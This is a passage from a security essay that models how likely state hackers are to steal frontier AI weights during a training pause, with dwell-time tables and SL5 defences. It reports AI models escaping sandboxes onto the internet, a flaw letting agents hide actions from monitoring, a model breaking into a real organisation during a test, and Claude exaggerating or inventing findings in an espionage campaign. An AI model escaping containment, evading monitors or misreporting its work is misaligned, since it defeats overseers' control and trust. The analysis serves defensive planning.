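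The part in square brackets is the chance that at least three events occur during a pause of T days. The expected number of events in that time is x. The chance of no events is e^(−x), the chance of exactly one is xe^(−x), and the chance of exactly two is (x²/2)e^(−x). Subtracting these from 1 leaves the chance of three or more.

With the 393-day average, each event has a 76% chance of being a finished stage rather than a detection, so with no time limit the intruder has a 44.5% chance of finishing all three stages before being detected. In a one-year pause we would expect 3.9 events, and the chance of at least three is 75%. Multiplying 44.5% by 75% gives a 33% chance of theft within the year.

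### From two weeks to two years

The next table shows the chance of theft for three average times to discovery. We derived the 176-day average from Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage, assuming a constant daily chance of discovery. The five-year average is a stress case based on Volt Typhoon's longest known stays.

| Average time to discovery | Two weeks | 90 days | One year | Two years | No time limit |
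|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 176 days | 0.02% | 3% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| 393 days | 0.02% | 3% | 33% | 44% | 45% |
| Five years | 0.02% | 4% | 51% | 79% | 82% |

A two-week pause adds almost no risk on these assumptions, because the intruder would have to finish three stages in two weeks when each usually takes four months. The quality of the defence hardly matters over such a short time. With 393-day discovery, a six-week pause, the length of Anthropic's delay, carries a risk of only 0.5%, though that is about 22 times the risk of a two-week pause.

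Most of the risk builds up between three months and two years into a pause. If discovery takes 393 days, the risk rises by 30 percentage points between day 90 and the end of the first year, and by another 10 in the second year. All later years together add less than one point.

The risk levels off because the intruder eventually either steals the weights or is caught. The chance that the intruder is still hidden and still working towards the weights is 76% after 90 days, 17% after a year and 1% after two years.

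These figures include only thefts during the pause, and an intruder who is still hidden when it ends can carry on. They also apply only if the foothold exists. If a developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it has such an intruder, the 44% risk for a two-year pause falls to about 9%.

After that, the risk keeps growing only if hackers get in again. Suppose new groups break in at an average rate of one a year, starting with the first day of the pause, and each has the same chances as the original intruder. With 393-day discovery, the chance of at least one theft is 43% after one year, 68% after two and 92% after five. This treats the break-ins as independent, but a developer that caught one group would probably search harder for others.

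### How fast, and in how many stages?

The one-year length of the route is a guess, and it matters at least as much as dwell time. If a spy could get through all three stages in about a week, the time Mandiant's red teams need in an ordinary company, the chance of theft would be 92% in a two-week pause, and a longer pause would add very little to that risk. Calling a two-week pause safe therefore assumes that the developer is much harder to steal from than an ordinary company.

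The number of stages matters too. The next table keeps the average time to discovery at 393 days and varies the intruder's route.

| Route to the weights | 90 days | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages, six months in all | 16% | 63% | 65% |
| Three stages, one year in all | 3% | 33% | 44% |
| Three stages, two years in all | 0.5% | 10% | 20% |
| One stage of one year | 20% | 44% | 51% |
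| Ten stages, one year in all | 0.02% | 27% | 41% |

With a single stage, an intruder needs only one lucky break, which could come on the first day, so the chance of theft in a two-week pause is nearly 4%. That is about 160 times as high as with three stages. With ten stages, an intruder would need many lucky breaks in quick succession to finish early, so even a three-month pause adds almost no risk. The number of stages matters much less over two years.

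A developer with well-separated defences should be closer to the three-stage or ten-stage routes. But a single careless copy of the weights can remove most of the stages. If the copy is on a laptop that a spy already controls, the spy only has to copy the file. According to *Security*, a presentation published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects this to become rarer.

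Stealing research secrets is also closer to the single-stage route, because a spy can learn some of them just by seeing a screen, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

Some stages have a minimum length that luck can't shorten. At 1 GB a day, for example, copying a 200 GB version of the weights takes 200 days, so nobody can start and finish copying them within a 90-day pause. If the other two stages still average four months each, the chance of theft with a discovery time of 393 days is 19% in one year and 34% in two.

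### An intruder with a head start

The results so far are for an intruder who has made no progress before the pause begins, but a group already inside may have had months to work. The next table shows what happens if the group has already finished some of the three stages, again with 393-day discovery.

| Stages left on the first day | Two weeks | 90 days | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
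| Three | 0.02% | 3% | 33% | 44% |
| Two | 0.6% | 15% | 53% | 58% |
| One | 11% | 47% | 75% | 76% |

An intruder who is already halfway to the goal falls between the last two rows. With only one stage left, most of the risk comes in the first three months, and extending the pause from one year to two adds hardly any. So a developer can't call a short pause safe without some idea of how far an intruder could have got before the pause began.

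One way to have a head start is to control the account of somebody who already works with the weights. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI development scenario AI 2027, Dean (2025) assumed that in late 2024 about 1,000 employees at leading American developers could interact with model weights in their daily research. The number may be much lower now, but if the assumption was roughly right, a group could have got through the first stage by taking over any one of those employees' accounts.

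Developers' own rules may not cover this case. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic announced that it was using a stricter set of protections called ASL-3, it dropped the requirement that they stop theft by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted this, since outsiders didn't know how many employees had such access. A spy with one of those employees' logins would have much of the same access.

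### Activity and patience

The calculation also assumes that the chance of discovery doesn't depend on what the intruder is doing, but intruders who do more are easier to notice, most of all while they copy the weights. If the daily chance of discovery were ten times as high during the last stage as during the other two, the intruder's chance of succeeding with no time limit would fall from 45% to 14%.

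Average dwell times may hide some of this effect because they include long quiet periods, some of which probably came after the hackers had taken what they wanted. While the BRICKSTORM hackers were active, their daily chance of discovery may have been well above one in 393.

On the other hand, the copying may attract less attention than a developer would hope. Dean reports a poll of ten participants in an AI security forecasting session in January 2025, who put the chance at 47% that the US government would learn within a month that a state had stolen frontier weights. Ten people's guesses are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that a theft would be obvious.

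An intruder can also choose to work more slowly. Suppose a group works at half speed and this halves its daily chance of being found. Its chance of success in a two-year pause is then 33%, the same as a full-speed group's in one year. With no time limit, both groups have a 45% chance, so the slower group gains nothing by being careful.

But suppose working at half speed cuts the daily chance of discovery to a quarter. In a one-year pause, the slow group has a 16% chance of success, compared with 33% for the fast group. In a two-year pause, both have a 44% chance. With no time limit, the slow group has a 65% chance, compared with 45% for the fast group. A long pause can therefore make it worthwhile to work slowly. This could also explain the year of near silence reported at F5, if staying quiet made those hackers much harder to find.

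### Other victims' dwell times

The 176-day and 393-day averages come from past victims in many industries, so they may be too high or too low for an AI developer. AI tools could also shorten both periods.

Even for the past victims, an average can mislead if intruders vary a lot in skill. Suppose half of the groups that break in are clumsy and stay hidden for 45 days on average, while the other half are skilled and average five years. The median stay is still about 122 days, as in Mandiant's espionage cases. But a new intruder has a 40% chance of stealing the weights during a two-year pause, compared with 21% if all intruders were equally easy to find. Nearly all of that 40% comes from the skilled half.

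Skilled groups stay 40 times as long, so if both kinds have been breaking in equally often for a long time, skilled groups also make up about 98% of the intruders inside on the day a pause begins. For an intruder chosen at random that day, the chance of theft over the next two years is 77%, even ignoring any progress the group has already made.

### Could any defence hold for two years?

A developer planning a two-year pause would want to know how likely its defences are to last that long, but definitions of security levels rarely include a probability. RAND gives neither a percentage nor a number of years for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security staff from frontier AI companies, says only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable states.

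Dean's version of the levels is more precise. A developer reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing the weights in under two months. Two months is short for a state, whose operations can last a year or more. A 5% risk that recurred independently every two months would reach 46% over two years. The risk grows even more in the three-stage race with 393-day discovery, from about 1% after two months to 44% after two years. A developer could easily pass a two-month test and still have weak protection for a two-year pause.

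Some people in AI safety take SL5 to mean much more, an 80 to 90% chance that even one of China's three highest-priority hacking operations of the year would fail to steal the weights within two years. Someone with a background in formal security work argues instead that nobody can protect a file in use against such an operation for that long. In this person's view, RAND's measures overlook many ordinary spying techniques, and companies would refuse to isolate their networks and check their suppliers as strictly as SL5 requires, adopting weaker measures and calling them equivalent.

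Against a single foothold, 80% protection over two years is a modest goal. The 176-day row of the first table gives 79%, and a developer that found intruders in 105 days on average would reach 90%. But a state with a billion dollars to spend wouldn't depend on one foothold. With three independent footholds, each with a 21% chance of success, the chance of theft is 50%. If the state made ten attempts and the developer wanted to keep the total risk to 20%, each attempt could have only a 2.2% chance of success. To achieve that in the three-stage race, the developer would have to find each intruder in about 47 days on average, against hackers whose expertise RAND puts years ahead of anything publicly known.

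RAND's experts estimated how likely a single operation is to succeed with each method of attack, and RAND likewise warns that the chance of at least one success is higher if many operations are likely. It also assumes that some methods of attack are still unknown to security experts, which partly supports the complaint about missing techniques.

Faster detection alone therefore seems unlikely to provide 80 to 90% protection against a top-priority operation. A physical limit on how much data can leave might. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in isolated "weight enclaves" with such a limit, which is meant to prevent theft even if every other measure fails. If the limit works and is low enough, the number of footholds matters much less, because it can stop ten intruders as well as one. A state could still look for a way around it, such as bribing people who are allowed to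 carry disks out.

It is less clear whether companies would accept such barriers. Thiergart and colleagues also call for a network with no outside connections, which is one of the measures sceptics expect companies to refuse. In their draft, they thank the heads of security at OpenAI and Fluidstack and the deputy head at Anthropic, among others. So people in these companies are at least discussing the idea, though Thiergart and colleagues note that those they thank don't necessarily endorse all of the draft. They also leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

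Dean also reports a poll at an AI security workshop in November 2024, in which 17 of 27 participants agreed that no AI company would manage to put SL5 in place without legal pressure and government help. Five disagreed. Twenty-one expected a state to steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried about theft than most, but they also know more about it.

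The dispute is about a level of protection, SL5, that doesn't seem to exist yet. Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. A developer that began a two-year pause before then would have to rely on weaker defences for at least part of it.

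The sceptical view doesn't cover weights that a developer has moved to offline storage for the length of a pause, because it is about a file in use. Spies would have to bribe somebody or break in physically to get those weights, and hackers' dwell times in computer networks are a poor guide to how long that would take.

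## Does a pause help the intruder or the defender more?

The risk of theft is a reason not to pause only if pausing would increase that risk, which depends on how intruders and defenders use the time.

### The same spy without a pause

A developer that keeps training gives a spy more to steal. Every new model also brings new machines, programs and copies of the weights, and somebody can misconfigure any of them. In spring 2026 Anthropic was creating RL environments faster than its systems could check them, and it traced an error in some training runs to misconfigured software. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, during which staff flagged problems in more than 10% of those environments. These flaws affected training rather than security, but they show how mistakes build up when people change systems faster than anyone can check them.

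A freeze can help an intruder too. A developer that regularly replaces servers and passwords may cut off intruders without knowing about them. If nothing changes for two years, a stolen password may keep working, and the intruder's knowledge of the network stays up to date.

A pause doesn't necessarily change how many hacking groups are inside a developer's network on the day it finishes a dangerous model. Suppose one group breaks in each year and stays hidden for 393 days on average, as in the BRICKSTORM cases. After several years, about 1.1 groups will be inside on a typical day, with or without a pause. If the developer uses the pause to halve both the number of break-ins and the time it takes to find them, the average drops to about 0.3.

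Very skilled groups are different, because they can accumulate. Suppose one such group breaks in each year, starting a year ago, and stays for five years on average. If the dangerous model is a year away, we would expect about 1.6 groups inside when it arrives. If a two-year pause delays it until three years from now, we would expect about 2.8. The developer would have to find some of them during the pause to end up no worse off.

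### How long a stolen model stays valuable

Amodei estimates that American developers rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months, which suggests roughly how quickly a stolen model becomes outdated. If the lead is nine months and everyone keeps training, a Chinese developer that steals the best American model today gains about nine months, and has to steal again to stay level.

If only the American developer pauses, its Chinese rival catches up after about nine months, so a theft in the second year would do much less harm than one in the first few months. In the three-stage calculation, with discovery after 393 days on average, the chance of theft is 25% in the first nine months and 44% over two years. The two-year figure therefore overstates the risk from theft in a one-sided pause, though the American developer would lose its lead even without a theft.

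If both countries halt training, a stolen model stays at the frontier as long as the halt lasts. A government could run it in secret, or resume training from it when the agreement ends or breaks down. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stealing weights could wipe out years of technological advantage and worsen a race between countries. A nine-month lead is smaller, but it might be enough to wreck an agreement between governments that don't trust each other.

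Whether a pause makes theft worse also depends on which harm from theft worries us most. If it is what a stolen model could do, such as help with weapons, a theft after a two-year halt is less bad than one after two years of racing, when the thief could take a much more advanced model. Theft matters most during a coordinated halt if the main worry is that one country will lose its lead.

### Taking the weights offline

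RAND assumes that developers need their models online nearly all the time, usually so that customers can send requests. This need limits how well a developer can isolate the weights, at least for a commercial product. But a model that nobody uses during a pause doesn't have to be online, so its developer could encrypt the weights, copy them to a few disks, lock the disks in separate buildings and erase every copy on a connected machine. A model of 2,000 GB fits on one ordinary hard disk. The developer could also split the decryption key among several people, so that one bribed employee couldn't unlock the file alone.

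The hard part is finding every copy of a model, because a spy needs only one that the developer has forgotten. Developers save versions during training and often make smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and there may be backups of all of these.

Storing the weights offline also doesn't remove the intruder, who can still read research documents on the office network and wait for the weights to come back online.

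A slowdown could lead companies to use existing models more widely, which could put the weights on even more machines. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that if automated AI research becomes too risky, companies should move staff and computing power to safer work, including safety research, running existing models for more users, and building applications on them. When OpenAI moved paused work to more secure systems in August 2026, it prioritized safety and alignment research, much of which requires running the models.

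If staff keep using the model, the developer loses most of the benefit of storing it offline. As a compromise, the developer could lock away its most capable model and let researchers study an older one, or bring the best model back online for short periods. If it were online for one month in every six, the weights would be exposed for only four months of a two-year pause. A spy could still use the other 20 months to take over the accounts needed to reach the weights.

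### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

Many of the controls that both companies introduced to contain their own models should also hinder spies. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stronger protection and encryption of model weights, among other controls. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, a model it was preparing for release, wherever that work didn't yet meet the new requirements.

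OpenAI also redesigned its research network so that someone who takes over one program must get past another barrier to reach the internet or other internal networks. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that accounts hold even when they don't need them. It was also improving how it collected and monitored security logs. Standing privileges and poor logs help a spy who plans to stay for a year.

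OpenAI reported that the work was very expensive and delayed its research, and it estimated that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. A human spy could probably have used some of the same flaws, so even a short pause can remove ways to reach the weights.

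Earlier in 2026, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

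Anthropic paused some training in the summer so it had time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). But its largest security effort began months earlier, in early April. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

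These teams cut the number of people and automated programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. They also set the company's computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

So Anthropic made substantial security improvements in a few months without a general halt in training. It freed the people it needed by stopping other work. A longer pause would free more, provided the company didn't assign them to other research. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing model theft as a priority and says that many of its goals will need large company-wide efforts. In a later report on break-ins by its models, Anthropic said that one reason to support a coordinated slowdown is that security needs to improve faster than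 AI capabilities.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that companies should use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place, "which still seem to be missing".

In their posts about these changes, neither company mentioned searching for spies already inside its network. In one case at Anthropic, a week of deliberate searching found what months of routine monitoring had missed. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, one of the company's models broke into a real organisation's systems in April during a test that an outside company ran, and nobody noticed for about three months. Anthropic began going through its test records on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure, and reported three such incidents a week later. Spies would probably be harder to find, since they would try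 much harder to cover their tracks.

### The SL5 standard

Protection against the most capable states would take much longer to build. In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues assume the same attackers as RAND does for its top security level, and add that these attackers may use access their governments have developed over decades. A developer therefore has to plan for spies who already have a way in, perhaps through one of its suppliers.

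The standard is mainly for developers close to automating their own research. Such a developer might earn more by using its best models internally than by selling access to them, so locking the weights away would be very costly. Thiergart and colleagues try to protect the weights while staff and automated researchers are using the model.

Their design has an outer network that has no connection to the outside world but can link several of the developer's sites through encrypted lines. This network contains the weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks where models train and run. Each enclave must be in a single building. Programs must be tested and approved before they can run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers can experiment more freely in the outer network, on machines that don't hold the weights.

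Thiergart and colleagues want to limit how much data can leave an enclave so that theft is infeasible "within acceptable time scales", but they list the exact limit as an open question. For a pause, the time scale would have to cover the pause's full length plus however long a spy might have been copying data before the pause began.

The buildings must be shielded against stray radio signals, have two sets of interlocking doors at each entrance, and contain no wireless devices. At least two specially cleared people must be present at all times. Staff with the most sensitive access would go through a new background check every 13 months, which means once or twice during a two-year pause, and the company would monitor them between checks.

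AI chips also need new security features that keep sensitive data in memory the rest of the computer can't read, even if a hacker controls it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully meet this requirement, because their memory protection depends on the computer's main processor. Chip makers need years to develop such features and have to include them before they finalise a design, so an AI developer can't wait until a pause begins to order them.

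The first draft deals mainly with buildings, hardware and other things that developers must plan years ahead. Even once this groundwork is done, the weights could be stolen during the planned six-month switch to SL5. If SL5 stopped every theft from the day it was ready, the chance that the weights would already have been stolen is 14% after six months, compared with 44% after two years, in the three-stage calculation with 393-day discovery. A developer that started the groundwork on the first day of a two-year pause would get almost no protection from that work before the pause ended, though it would help protect later models.

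Simpler measures, such as Anthropic's block on outgoing traffic, can be ready in time, but they are weaker and may not be enough against a leading state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and warns that closing the gaps would take large investments in hardware, software, staff and buildings. IFP wants the US government to agree guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Developers could then copy a tested design, but only if the government finished it before they needed it.

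### Getting a spy out for good

A developer that has stopped training can switch off much of its research network and rebuild it. The Littleton utility did this with its own network, but the phone companies fighting Salt Typhoon could not.

Rebuilding a network is safer than deleting only the malware investigators find, because hackers prepare for eviction. The BRICKSTORM hackers kept spare ways back in and, at one victim, set a new backdoor to stay silent for months. A developer that cleaned its network during an 11-day pause would therefore have to keep watching it for many months, and would be safer keeping the weights offline during that time.

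A long pause is better than a short one in this respect, because two weeks is too little time to rebuild a network and check that the intruder hasn't returned.

To keep a spy out, the developer also needs to know how the spy got in, and that depends on old logs. Suppose a spy breaks in on 1 July 2026, the developer begins a two-year pause on 1 January 2027, and its staff find the spy on 1 October 2028. Even if the developer keeps logs for two years, far longer than the usual 90 days, they go back only to 1 October 2026 and miss the break-in by three months. The developer could then rebuild everything else and still leave the original way in open.

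### Measures that match the dwell times

A developer should therefore keep its logs for the length of the pause plus at least a year, because a spy may have been inside before the pause began. The simplest rule would be to stop deleting logs as soon as managers start planning a pause. Thiergart and colleagues also call for logs on AI chips that reveal tampering. Storing two or three years of logs would probably cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

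The first thorough search for intruders should happen before the pause, and preferably before anyone announces it. If the weights are about to go offline, a spy who can already reach them has a strong reason to copy them quickly. A spy who reads company email might learn of the plan before most employees do, so as few people as possible should know about the search and the date of the pause.

In the three-stage calculation, a search on the first day with a 50% chance of finding the spy cuts the two-year risk from 44% to 22%. Three more searches, six months apart, would cut it to 13% if each independently had a 50% chance of success. Later searches would probably help less than that, because a team that misses a hiding place once may well miss it again, so a different team should do some of them. Every search should include the edge devices.

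The developer should also cancel every password and key on the first day of the pause and again every few months. That would force a spy to come back for new ones, as Volt Typhoon had to, but it would help defenders notice the spy only if they were watching the servers that store the passwords.

Outsiders may notice a spy before the victim does, as they did for 34% of the victims in Mandiant's 2025 cases. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies do more to counter threats to AI companies. For this to help, someone at the developer has to know which officials might call, so that they don't mistake a real warning for a scam, as the manager of Littleton's utility did when the FBI called.

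The end of a pause needs as much care as the beginning, because a patient spy may have been waiting for it. The developer should search the network once more and replace all passwords and keys before it brings anything back online, even if this makes the pause a few weeks longer.

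## Will AI in attack and defence change these time scales?

The dwell times recorded so far come from operations that people ran at human speed. The BRICKSTORM hackers, for example, mostly worked during Beijing office hours. AI could help a spy reach the weights faster, but it could also help defenders find the spy sooner. A developer planning a pause would want to know which effect is likely to be larger.

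### Are attacks already faster?

Hackers now often exploit flaws before a patch is released. In 2018 they started exploiting them an average of 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024 the average was one day before the patch, and Mandiant estimates that in 2025 it was seven days before. A developer at RAND's SL3, which allows seven days to install a critical update, could therefore be exposed to a typical flaw for two weeks.

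AI can't explain most of this change. Nearly all of it had happened by 2024, when the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. A few extreme cases can also shift an average a long way. If hackers exploited 39 flaws a week after each was patched and one flaw 550 days before its patch, the average would also be about seven days before the patch.

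Another of Mandiant's figures has even less to do with AI. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another gang. The median time between break-in and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes this to the first gang now often installing the second gang's tools during the break-in. This doesn't speed up spies who do all their own work.

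Palo Alto Networks thinks AI is making attacks faster, but says most breaches still succeed because of preventable gaps in security. Mandiant is more sceptical. It found that hackers used AI to save time, mainly in early work such as researching targets and writing malware, but it doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Mandiant's assessment is a good reason not to blame AI for the dwell times of 2025, but it is a weaker guide to 2026 because more capable models appeared that spring.

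### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

The best-documented case of spies using AI for most of their work dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. The AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, and people mainly chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, the AI worked for two to six hours and the person worked for five to 20 minutes.

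Anthropic doesn't say how long human hackers would have needed for the same jobs, so we can't work out how much faster the AI was. The group attacked many targets at once with few people, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so people had to check its work.

Anthropic could see the campaign because the hackers were using its service. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. In a report on detecting AI hackers, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out that no AI company can watch what a group does with a model it runs on its own computers.

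The group also seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer operations. So a break-in that takes an AI a few hours can still start a stay that lasts months.

### What simulated attacks leave out

AISI tests models on simulated company networks. Taking over one of these completely, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

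A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

The 20 hours measure how hard the task is for a person, not how long the models took. AISI plots the models' progress against the amount of text they processed.

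The simulated networks were also much easier targets than a leading AI developer. They were small, with weak security and no active defenders, and the models started with access to them. The models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. A spy who wants to stay hidden for a year has to avoid those actions. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

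The trend may matter more for a long pause than any single result. In separate, narrower tests, AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, based on the time human experts need for them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. If the length doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow by about 7% during a two-week pause and about 34-fold during a two-year pause.

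If only one developer halted training, its rivals' models would keep improving, and spies could use some of them. A halt by all developers should slow the growth in what spies can do with AI, but wouldn't stop it completely, because they could still learn to get more out of existing models.

### Work and waiting

How much AI speeds up a theft depends on how much of the time the spy spends working rather than waiting for something, such as an engineer's mistake.

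Suppose a group needs a year on average to get from its foothold to the weights, and spends 65 days of that working and 300 days waiting. If AI makes the work ten times faster but doesn't shorten the waiting, the group still needs about 306 days. In the three-stage calculation with a discovery time of 393 days, this raises the chance of theft by day 90 only from 3% to 5%.

AI could also cut some of the waiting. Hackers who can use it to find a new flaw don't need to wait for an engineer's mistake, and some intrusions may be quiet simply because the hackers are busy with other victims.

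### Finding flaws before a spy does

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counts the serious flaws recorded for 21 organisations around the time Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, which had early access, reported that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing (attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses) in under three weeks.

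It isn't clear how much of this was due to the new model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for the project, so the companies may have searched much harder than before. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Older models can still be useful on systems that nobody has checked so thoroughly. When AISI used several frontier models to test its own cloud systems, every model found something worth fixing.

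Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it, and Epoch AI's figures don't show how quickly the organisations did. It expects that if models like Mythos became widely available, companies would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

In the two-clock calculation, fixing flaws mostly slows the intruder. It should also reduce new break-ins, but it does little to expose a spy who is already inside with a valid password.

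### Does AI find intruders sooner?

AI could help most with the alerts that nobody has time to check. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study by Tariq and colleagues, which found that security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and never review 67% of them. If an unreviewed alert is as likely as any other to reveal a spy, a team that used AI to review them all would find spies about three times as fast, after about 130 days on average instead of 393. The risk of theft in a two-year pause would then fall from 44% to 14%.

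But this works only if the hackers set off alerts. The BRICKSTORM hackers chose machines that couldn't run the usual security tools, so reviewing more alerts from other machines might never have exposed them.

The benefits measured so far come after an alarm, when defenders investigate and respond. In one controlled test, analysts with AI help finished their investigations 45 to 61% faster than those without it, and more accurately. In an exercise with an AI assistant called CyberAlly, the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. That is very useful against ransomware, but it saves only six and a half hours when a spy has already been inside for 393 days before the first alarm.

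Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that independent evaluations of these tools in real operations "remain scarce". Nobody appears to have published a measurement of AI's effect on dwell time in real networks. Better detection may at first lengthen reported dwell times, as it did after European police began notifying more victims.

AI may also make intruders harder to find. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI hackers to vary their behaviour more than human hackers do, and to blend in with companies' own AI agents. AI developers probably run more of these agents than almost anyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI's own agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised.

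### When both sides use AI

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on simulated networks, first alone and then against AI defenders that could secure machines and respond to intrusions. AISI's simulations have no such defenders. On two networks, of six and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target when there were no defenders and none against the best defence. In a simulation built for military training, it took over all 16 machines without defenders and none with them. On a simulated company network, the defenders slowed its progress threefold and reduced the number of machines it took over by 45%.

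Fast detection alone may not stop an attacker. On the company network, a smaller defending model spotted the attacker ten times as fast as the frontier model did. But it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The two-clock calculation assumes that discovery ends the intrusion, so it would have been much too optimistic here.

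These results come from a security firm testing its own small model, so independent researchers should repeat them. The six-machine and 30-machine tests lasted only an hour each, so they show how AI defenders cope with an attacker who moves quickly, but not how they would cope with a spy who does almost nothing for a year.

### Running the clocks ten times faster

Nobody has measured how much AI will speed up either side, so we can only change the inputs and see what happens. The next table starts from the same three stages, which together take a year on average, and the same 393-day discovery time. "Ten times faster" means that the spy completes all three stages in 36.5 days on average, or that the developer finds the spy in about 39 days.

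| Who becomes ten times faster | Two weeks | 90 days | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02% | 3% | 33% | 44% |
| Only the intruder | 11% | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Only the defender | 0.02% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Both | 9% | 44% | 45% | 45% |

If AI speeds up only the intruder, even a six-week pause carries a 63% risk, so a short pause is no longer safe. If AI speeds up only the defender, the risk stays below 2% however long the pause lasts.

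If AI makes attackers and defenders both ten times faster, the final risk stays the same but is reached ten times sooner. A 90-day pause then carries the same risk as a 900-day pause at the old speed. Beyond the first three months, the length of the pause hardly matters, and the developer can reduce the risk much more by detecting intruders faster than by ending the pause early. To keep the long-run risk from the faster intruder at 20%, the developer would have to find the intruder in about 17 days on average.

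The mathematical model of layered security in *Defense in Depth* (2019) leads to a similar conclusion. In this model, the chance of catching an attacker at each barrier depends on the detection rate multiplied by the time the attacker spends there. If attackers get through ten times as fast and defenders detect them at ten times the rate, the chance of catching them stays the same.

AI could also let a state run many more intrusions at once. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) finds that a few more or slightly better layers of defence may be enough to hold off vastly more independent attackers, though Lohn calls his models simplifications. In the three-stage calculation, the number of extra stages needed depends heavily on how quickly intruders are discovered. If discovery takes 393 days, an intruder has a 76% chance of getting through each stage, so a developer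 facing ten times as many intruders would need nine extra stages to keep the expected number of thefts from rising. If discovery takes 39 days, the chance per stage is 24%, and two extra stages would be enough.

The speed of both sides may also change during the pause. Suppose the intruder's speed doubled every 4.7 months from the first day, the rate AISI estimated in February for task length, while discovery still took 393 days. The risk would be 0.03% after two weeks, 6% after 90 days and 61% after a year. There is no particular reason to expect speed to follow task length so closely, but a developer planning a long pause shouldn't assume that an intruder's speed will stay the same throughout.

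### Limits that AI can't speed up

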